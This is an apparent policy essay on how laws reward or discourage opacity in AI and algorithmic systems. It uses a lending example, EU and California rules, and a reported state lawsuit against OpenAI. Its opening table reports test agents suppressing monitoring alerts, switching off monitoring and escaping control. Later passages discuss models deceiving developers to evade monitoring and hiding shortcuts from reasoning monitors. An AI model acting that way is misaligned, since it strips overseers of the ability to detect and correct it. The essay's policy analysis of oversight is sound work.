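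| Agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring | OpenAI's report, October 2026 | Claims about safety were deceptive |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | OpenAI's research, November 2026 | The danger is growing |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests | OpenAI's answer to investigators | The known attacks may be a small part of the problem |
| Testing was secure and closely monitored | OpenAI's earlier public statements | The company misled the public |

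According to Boone, OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and had published technical and independent reports. He objected that the state had singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If he is right, the state may have singled out OpenAI partly because the company had written more about the problem.

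The state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, though none of what follows has been proved. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, which leaves at least 53 that it had counted but not announced. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

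Without OpenAI's October and November reports, the state would have lost two useful admissions but not its main story, because Hugging Face discovered the attack. If OpenAI had published all 80 incidents, Bonta could still have used the larger total, but he couldn't have contrasted it with the smaller one. If OpenAI had never counted the incidents, it couldn't have admitted to 80, but it would have had an even weaker answer to the charge of poor monitoring.

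The complaint therefore makes it look dangerous for a developer to withhold known incidents. It also makes it safer to promise less, because the deception claims, like the harassment claims against Yolo, depend on assurances the company didn't have to give. Developers still have some reason not to investigate small failures, which is another example of Sanchirico's evidence non-creation. A company that looks carefully will find more failures than one that doesn't, and an outsider comparing the totals may wrongly blame the more careful one.

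The fines may be too small to change much. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people deceived, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. Those would matter more to the company, and none of them depends on OpenAI having published reports.

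Four non-profit organisations used developers' candid statements more broadly that month, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes leaders of all five companies on the dangers of AI. It cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that there is roughly a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

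Anthropic had little choice but to include that warning, because securities law punishes companies that hide serious risks from investors. Several of the other quotations are about ten years old, so a company would gain little by becoming more discreet now. The plaintiffs also criticize the developers for opacity, calling the models "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand" and arguing that this is why the companies can't protect the public. A developer that hid its reasoning logs and safety tests would make that argument easier to make.

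### What the law makes developers disclose

Three sets of rules now push towards disclosure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with duties in the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Developers of the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. That report has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and specify how the developer intends the model to behave, including its principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions and what it should refuse. The AI Office sees most of this, while the public gets summaries where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

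California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish more. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must release each new frontier model with a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and these reports are exempt from public records requests. Lying about catastrophic risk can cost up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble SB 53, is due to apply from January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports.

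SB 53 mainly holds a company to its own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had already broken the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) how little the law requires: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Companies may change their plans but may not violate them. A developer that promises a specific test before every release can therefore break the law by skipping it, while one that promises only "appropriate evaluation" could probably skip the same test legally. This rewards vague plans, though the statute limits this by listing topics that every plan must cover.

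The definition of an incident has gaps too. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer would often discover such deception by reading the model's reasoning. If the reasoning became unreadable, the developer might have fewer incidents to report, even if the model deceived it just as often.

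Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the EU code deals directly with readable reasoning. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, including the models' chains of thought where these exist. The code also mentions transparency into such reasoning as an example of an emerging safeguard. None of the three requires a developer to keep reasoning readable, so a developer that switched to a model that reasons in numbers would have less to hand over.

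The duty to justify remaining risks could discourage that switch. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers how a developer could argue that a model is safe because others can read its reasoning. The developer would have to show that the model can't do anything catastrophic without writing its reasoning down, and that the text remains monitorable or another model can translate it into monitorable text. It concludes that this needs significant technical progress. But a developer whose model has no readable reasoning couldn't make this argument, and would have to persuade the AI Office by other means, such as stricter limits on what the model can access.

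### Why developers disclose less than they did

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, partly because the set of companies changed and the questions got harder. The index measures documentation more than legibility. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a point for naming the software that collects web pages and explaining how websites can opt out.

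Differences between companies are more informative than the average. In December 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. All three are American companies facing much the same law, so liability can't explain most of that gap. A better explanation is probably that IBM sells mainly to large organisations whose own lawyers and auditors want documentation.

Liability is a more plausible motive for secrecy about training data, one of the subjects on which developers disclose least. In February 2023 Meta listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the sources in its paper on the first LLaMA model. Authors cited that paper when they sued Meta for copyright infringement in July. Less than two weeks later Meta released Llama 2, with a paper that described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of that paper before the authors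 sued, so their case alone can't explain the change. But other copyright suits against AI developers had already begun, and naming a source was an obvious way to attract one. Meta also had a commercial reason to say less, because competitors would have liked to know the mix.

The two motives for hiding written reasoning should lead to different behaviour. A developer that fears only distillation can hide the full text from customers and still let a regulator or outside evaluator read it in confidence. If it fears lawsuits, it has a reason to delete the text early, keep evaluators away from it, or have lawyers direct the safety review so that the results stay privileged. Outsiders can't easily see which of these a company does, but evaluators who ask for access under the EU code will know whether they got it.

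## How rules could avoid rewarding opacity

In the invented lending example, the points table is worth 6 million a year to the lender and the boosted trees 7.2 million, mainly because the yearly chance of a proved violation, which costs 10 million, is 0.30 for the table and 0.10 for the trees. To stop opacity from paying, a rule has to close the gap of 1.2 million. Seven kinds of rule might affect it like this:

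| Rule | Change in the example | Points table | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Cover software by what it does | None, since the law already covers both | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Lighten duties for legible systems | Table's compliance cost falls from 1 to 0 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Presume a fault if a system is too complex to examine | Chance of proof for the trees rises to 0.30 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
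| Protect faults that a lender finds and fixes | Chance of proof for the table falls to 0.15 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Report how well a readable model would do | The report costs 0.1 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Audit the results of both designs | Chance of proof is 0.20 for both | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Forbid the opaque design | Trees unavailable | 6.0 | – |

These changes, like the original figures, are invented. They show which part of the lender's calculation each rule affects and roughly how large the effect has to be.

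### Covering software by what it does

New York City's hiring law and the EU's AI Act don't cover a hand-written checklist, however long or secret it is. Medical device rules can exclude a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same advice as a regulated insulin calculator. A legislature could avoid both gaps by defining the software a law covers by what it does, such as ranking job applicants, without mentioning how it was made.

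One example is a 2016 French law that requires public agencies to meet transparency duties whenever they use an algorithm to make, or help make, a decision about an individual. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by France's rights ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, counts even a spreadsheet that applies fixed criteria for a benefit as an algorithm.

The report also gives an example of why hand-written criteria matter. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a university, uses a formula that ranks applicants partly by how far their grades exceed their class average. The formula also favours pupils who have grants or come from a scheme that widens access to higher education. In 2023, pupils from that scheme made up 19% of the applicants the formula treated as eligible, compared with 3% under the education ministry's standard tool. People chose the criteria, so a law limited to machine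 learning would probably not apply to the formula, however much it changed who got in.

Coverage by function has the most effect where the opaque design would otherwise be exempt. Trees with no duties and no exposure would be worth 10.2 million to the lender, and covering them would cut their lead over the table from 4.2 million to 1.2 million. In hiring, though, coverage by function could weaken an existing incentive to choose a legible tool, because several AI laws now exempt the checklist. It would help the short scorecard with fitted weights, which now faces duties that don't apply to a secret 2,000-line rulebook.

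The main objection to broad laws is that they cover too much. Few people want a small charity to document every spreadsheet. Colorado therefore exempts calculators and some spreadsheets, but companies can design systems to qualify for each new exemption. Broad coverage also doesn't help people who never learn that software affected them. The Defender of Rights says it receives few complaints about algorithms partly because people can't see how an agency reached its decision.

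### Lighter duties for legible systems

The best-known reward of this kind is the FDA's exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations, although an opaque model can probably obtain it too. In the lending example, the table would still be 0.2 million behind if it were exempt from all compliance costs, because most of its disadvantage comes from legal exposure. The exemption would be enough if the lender also checked the table well enough to bring the chance of a proved violation below 0.28.

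An Austrian case shows that compliance paperwork can matter little to the owner of a readable score. In 2019 the national employment agency developed a statistical score that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. According to the Defender of Rights, the system gave lower scores to women, people with disabilities and people over 30. Having children lowered a woman's score but not a man's. The data protection authority declared the system unlawful and lost on appeal, but the agency stopped using it after the public controversy, so a lighter compliance burden would not have kept it in use.

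An exemption also gives lenders a reason to make opaque models look simple. Suppose a lender's table gives up to 10 points for each of nine familiar items, and up to 200 for a "customer quality score" that a vendor calculates with boosted trees. A clerk can still add up the total, but the vendor's score determines almost every decision. To prevent this, the exemption would have to require that an outsider can trace how each input was calculated, as well as the total. An examiner should also rerun past applications through the table. If the table reproduces only 96% of the lender's decisions, the lender is using some other rule, and the table is a post-hoc explanation of it.

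If more lenders switch to tables, more applicants may learn to game them, but a lender could qualify for the exemption by showing the full table only to examiners and courts.

### Presumptions against systems nobody can examine

A court can also presume that an opaque system was at fault unless its owner proves otherwise, so that the missing explanation counts against the owner. In the lending example, the table becomes the better choice once the chance of proof for the trees rises above 0.22, so the presumption doesn't have to make the two designs equally exposed.

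The most important existing example is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care, and it treats software as a product whatever technique its developers used. It applies to products that companies first sell or put into use from 9 December 2026, after the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date one day earlier.

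Suppose a patient collapses after an app recommends too much insulin. The patient normally has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused them damage. If the app uses a written formula, an expert may find that the formula mixed up two units of blood sugar. If it uses a learned model, the expert may see that the dose was too high but find nothing in the model that explains why.

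Under Article 9, once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the app's recommendation and a hospital record, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. According to the explanatory recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, the disclosed evidence can include new documents that the manufacturer compiles from the evidence it has.

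Article 10 then allows the patient to win without complete proof in several situations:

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The app was defective |
| The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | The app was defective |
| The app obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use and caused the harm | The app was defective |
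| The app was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of these the patient couldn't prove, or both |

The first presumption makes secrecy risky, and the last one makes complexity risky. The recitals name machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is difficult. But complexity alone doesn't make the manufacturer liable, because the patient still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, perhaps by finding other users with similar readings who also received excessive doses.

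The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A legible design helps most here, because the maker of the written formula can show exactly how the app arrived at the dose, while the maker of the learned model may have only statistics about other patients.

The directive would not change the lender's calculation, though, because it doesn't compensate people for being refused a loan or a job. It covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that people don't use professionally. The rise from 0.10 to 0.30 therefore illustrates what a similar rule for lending might do. The directive could change the calculation for manufacturers of medical software, but no court has yet applied it to a product it covers, so there is no evidence about whether they will change their designs.

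A manufacturer may also try to avoid creating evidence. Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never tested its app for excessive doses has no test results to withhold. The recitals address part of this problem by having the court presume a defect if a product can't keep logs that the law requires. Herbosch favours narrow safeguards of this kind, such as good documentation, within existing law. These would create evidence that courts could order companies to disclose.

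The maker of an opaque model might also try to escape liability by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. But the test is objective, so the company's own failure to understand the model isn't enough, and trials on simulated patients could reveal many faults that no one can find by reading the model. Under the recitals, a manufacturer should also remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

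Patients will also depend on their governments, which must write the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, although its consultation had ended on 12 November. Until a country passes its law, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

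### When the buyer can pass on the blame

Making developers pay can have an unwanted effect on their customers. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional who can use an AI system's advice to decide on a risky project. The professional can pay to check the advice, but checking finds only some of the errors.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer would earn 50 from a project whose failure would cost other people 200, and that the project has a 30% chance of failing even when the AI recommends it. If the engineer is liable, the expected result is 50 − 0.3 × 200 = −10, so the engineer declines. If the developer is liable, the engineer keeps the 50 either way and has less reason to check the advice. Concern about reputation can still stop the engineer, and in some versions of the model it makes professionals use AI less when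 the developer is liable than when they are liable themselves.

Developer liability gives developers a reason to make their systems more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability is preferable only if it makes users check the system. Applied to opacity, this suggests that a presumption should also apply to a buyer who could have chosen a legible product. Otherwise a hospital might buy the less legible tool because its maker will pay for the mistakes.

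### The European proposal that rewarded accessible evidence

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have rewarded legibility more directly. The European Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. A victim would have had to prove that the defendant was at fault, for example by skipping a required check of its training data, and that the AI system's output caused the damage. The court could then have presumed that the fault led to that output.

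For high-risk systems, the defendant could have avoided this presumption by showing that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the connection. The European Commission expected this exception to encourage transparency and record-keeping. A lender could have handed over its points table and required the victim to prove the connection in the usual way. A lender whose model used five hundred variables and several hundred trees would have found it much harder to show that the victim had a fair chance of proving it. For other AI systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the connection excessively difficult to prove.

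The proposal covered more than injury and property damage, so it might have helped rejected applicants in countries whose law compensates that kind of loss. But it used the AI Act's definition of AI, which would have left out a secret rulebook that people wrote by hand. A study for the European Parliament recommended turning the proposal into a liability law for software in general.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The official notice appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back.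 If they do, the exception for accessible evidence would be worth keeping.

### Protecting lenders that test themselves

A lender that looks for discrimination in its own system may create evidence for a plaintiff. A rule could bar outsiders from using the test results if the lender fixes what it finds. American credit law has such a privilege, which the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) put into regulation.

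CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* protects the report of a voluntary test, the data it produces, and any analysis or drafts. Government agencies and applicants can't obtain or use these in a case under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender must identify the likely cause and the extent of the problem, and take steps that are reasonably likely to correct it.

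The privilege covers only tests that create information the lender couldn't get from its loan files. The standard example is a pair of testers who pose as borrowers and differ only in a trait such as race. The privilege doesn't protect a statistical analysis of past loans or the lender's underwriting standards.

These limits fit automated lending badly. The easiest way to check a points table is to read it, but reading creates no new data, and a plaintiff can ask to see the table because it is an underwriting standard. The lender would have a better claim to the privilege if it ran 10,000 pairs of fictitious applicants through its system. It could do that with either design, but only a lender using the trees really needs to. The existing privilege may therefore be more useful for the opaque design.

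A broader privilege could have the same problem. If it halved the chance of proof for both designs, from 0.30 to 0.15 for the table and from 0.10 to 0.05 for the trees, the table would be worth 7.5 million and the trees 7.7 million. The table would be worth more only if its owner found and fixed faults more successfully than the trees' owner. That is plausible, because deleting one line is easier than retraining a model and checking whether another combination of variables has replaced the old proxy. But the privilege would have to protect careful reading of the table as well as experiments.

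Other conditions make the existing privilege less attractive. A lender loses it by voluntarily showing any part of the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, or by using them in its defence. The privilege doesn't apply in lawsuits based only on state law, and many disparate impact claims over unsecured loans may now be brought that way. Because Regulation B stopped recognising disparate impact in July 2026, a lender may also find it harder to argue that a test for unequal results checks its compliance with the regulation.

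Companies can also keep test results secret without having to repair anything. They can have lawyers direct the testing and then claim attorney-client privilege, as Workday did successfully. The credit regulation lets lenders claim both this privilege and the one that requires repairs. A lender that expects attorney-client privilege to keep its results secret has little reason to accept a duty to fix the system. Legislatures that want more faults corrected may therefore have to limit attorney-client privilege, which lawyers would strongly resist.

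An objection to the privilege is that a lender could learn it had harmed people and never tell them. The regulation partly prevents this by requiring the lender to compensate any individual applicant the test identifies as a victim. But the lender doesn't have to search its files for other victims. A court can use the results to set a penalty or remedy, but only after someone has proved a violation or the lender has admitted one. The privilege therefore helps future borrowers but can leave some past victims uninformed and uncompensated. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many faults lenders would miss without it.

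### Reporting how well a readable model would do

Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods would have been. The organisation would at least have to try them. The 2026 guidance for American banks also suggests comparing models, but it doesn't require the comparison model to be interpretable.

A report alone would change little for the lender, because even if it cost 0.1 million a year, the trees would still be ahead by 1.1 million. The report would matter more if others could act on it. An examiner could ask why the lender needs 500 variables to earn an extra 0.2 million. In a disparate impact case, a plaintiff could present the readable model as a less discriminatory alternative, so the report should cover gaps between groups as well as accuracy. If these uses raised the trees' chance of proof above 0.21, the lender would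 choose the table.

A lender could easily make the alternative look bad, however, by reporting a weak five-variable model like the one in *Unpacking the Black Box*, even if a readable model with all the variables would do nearly as well as the trees. A regulator could require both models to have access to the same data, or let outsiders compete to build the readable one. A competition would be more convincing, but lenders can't simply give customers' files to anyone who wants to enter.

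### Auditing both designs for the same harm

An auditor can compare approval rates without reading either system. If audits proved violations equally often under both designs, the table would net 0.8 million more than the trees, however likely proof was, because the trees cost 1 million more in compliance and earn only 0.2 million more. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which models are too complex.

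But a plaintiff can read the table in addition to using the audit. Suppose the audit alone gives a 0.20 chance of proof for either design, and reading the table raises the chance for that design to 0.30. The trees would then be worth 6.2 million and the table 6 million. Opacity remains slightly profitable unless the audit finds most of what a plaintiff would find by reading the table.

An audit is more likely to do this if it looks for a particular harm, just as targeted model summaries worked better than general ones in the test on credit files. For example, *Unpacking the Black Box* suggests that an insurer worried about unnecessary heart tests should examine the features of a hospital's model that may indicate over-testing.

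New York City could extend its audits of hiring tools to hand-written checklists fairly easily, because the auditor needs the same information about applicants either way. Enforcement is the harder problem, and it has been weak there.

Companies can also adjust a system to pass a known test. A lender audited on approval rates could approve more minority applicants but offer them smaller loans at higher interest, so the auditor would have to examine loan terms too. Small firms may have too few applicants from each group to measure differences between groups. Where the law requires proof of intent, as Regulation B now does, unequal results alone are not a violation, so the audit would do little to remove the trees' advantage in legal exposure.

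### Forbidding some opaque systems

France has also set an outright limit on which algorithms public bodies may use. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let agencies make more decisions about individuals entirely by algorithm. Opponents argued, among other things, that if an algorithm changed its own rules, nobody could know in advance which rules the agency would apply.

The Council upheld the law but attached conditions. An agency must understand its algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. Agencies therefore can't rely solely on algorithms "capable of revising the applicable rules themselves" (in the Defender of Rights' translation) without the agency's oversight and validation. The Council also ruled out fully automated decisions if the agency can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing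 a protected secret. SAS relied on trade secrecy for years in Houston, but a vendor can't use it to avoid this condition.

This is narrower than a ban on machine learning. A model that staff train, check and then leave unchanged isn't revising its own rules, so an agency might be able to use boosted trees. It could still have trouble giving the detailed explanation, and it is unclear whether a post-hoc explanation would be enough.

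The limits also apply only if the algorithm makes the decision alone. An agency could have an official click "approve" on every result and say that a person decided. The Defender of Rights questions how much people contribute to decisions that agencies describe as partly automated. It also asks whether the risk scores that family allowance offices use to select people for checks should themselves count as decisions. The EU court's reasoning about SCHUFA would support this if the offices rely heavily on the scores.

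A ban on black boxes would settle a private lender's choice but could make its predictions less accurate. Rudin suggests a narrower rule that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would still allow neural networks that read scans better than any interpretable model. In the lending example, however, the trees earn 0.2 million more than the table, so the lender would say the table doesn't perform equally well. The regulator would have to decide how large a difference to ignore, and the lender would have a reason to exaggerate the difference.

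### What carries over to frontier models

A frontier developer can't replace its model with a points table, so regulators would learn little from comparing that model with a readable one. Rules could still affect the choices the developer does have, such as whether to keep its model's reasoning readable and how much to disclose about failures.

The most useful idea from credit law is to protect companies that report and fix their faults. California exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests, but the state still used OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit. A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence if the developer filed it on time and corrected the fault.

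The credit privilege would be a poor model in one respect, because a lender loses it by publishing the results. Other developers and possible victims need to hear about AI incidents, so protection should depend on disclosure. It should also cover only the report, so that Hugging Face could still sue using its own records and a state could still question engineers about what happened. If the protection excluded incidents that the developer left out, OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to publish every incident it had counted.

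Such a rule could let a developer report the same kind of failure every month without consequences. Protection might therefore end if a reported failure happens again. Regulators would also need proof that the correction worked, since a model can be trained to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

Rules could also require developers to notify a regulator several months before they use a model that doesn't reason in readable text. Evaluators would have time to prepare tests that don't rely on the text, and developers could give notice in confidence to protect their plans from competitors. But this rule might miss cases where reasoning becomes less informative without the developer deciding to abandon readable text, as happened in Google's small training run.

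A duty to give notice should therefore depend on measurements of how many shortcuts a monitor can find by reading the model's reasoning. A developer could set tasks that tempt the model to take shortcuts, identify the shortcuts from its actions, and count how many a monitor would find from the reasoning alone. If the monitor recognised every shortcut that the reasoning mentioned, it would have found about 89 of every 100 at the start of Google's run and about 64 at the end. A rule that required notice below 80 of every 100 would have required the developer to report this drop.

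The presumption in product liability law suggests a stronger rule. A developer that gives up readable reasoning would have to provide better evidence of safety from other sources, for example by showing that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The EU's code of practice doesn't set a higher standard for such models.

This rule is also open to sham simplicity, because a model could write clear, reassuring reasoning that leaves out what matters. The lighter burden should therefore apply only if the reasoning passes a test like the one with shortcuts. A developer might also accept the heavier burden if a model with unreadable reasoning were much cheaper or more capable. The rule would then slow the shift to unreadable reasoning without preventing it, which may be all it should do if the developer can show that the model is safe.

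The Product Liability Directive would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It compensates people rather than companies, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes how recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the European debate about liability, including for harm during testing. A new liability law that applied only after release would give developers little reason to keep a model's reasoning readable during testing, when they know least about what the model will do.
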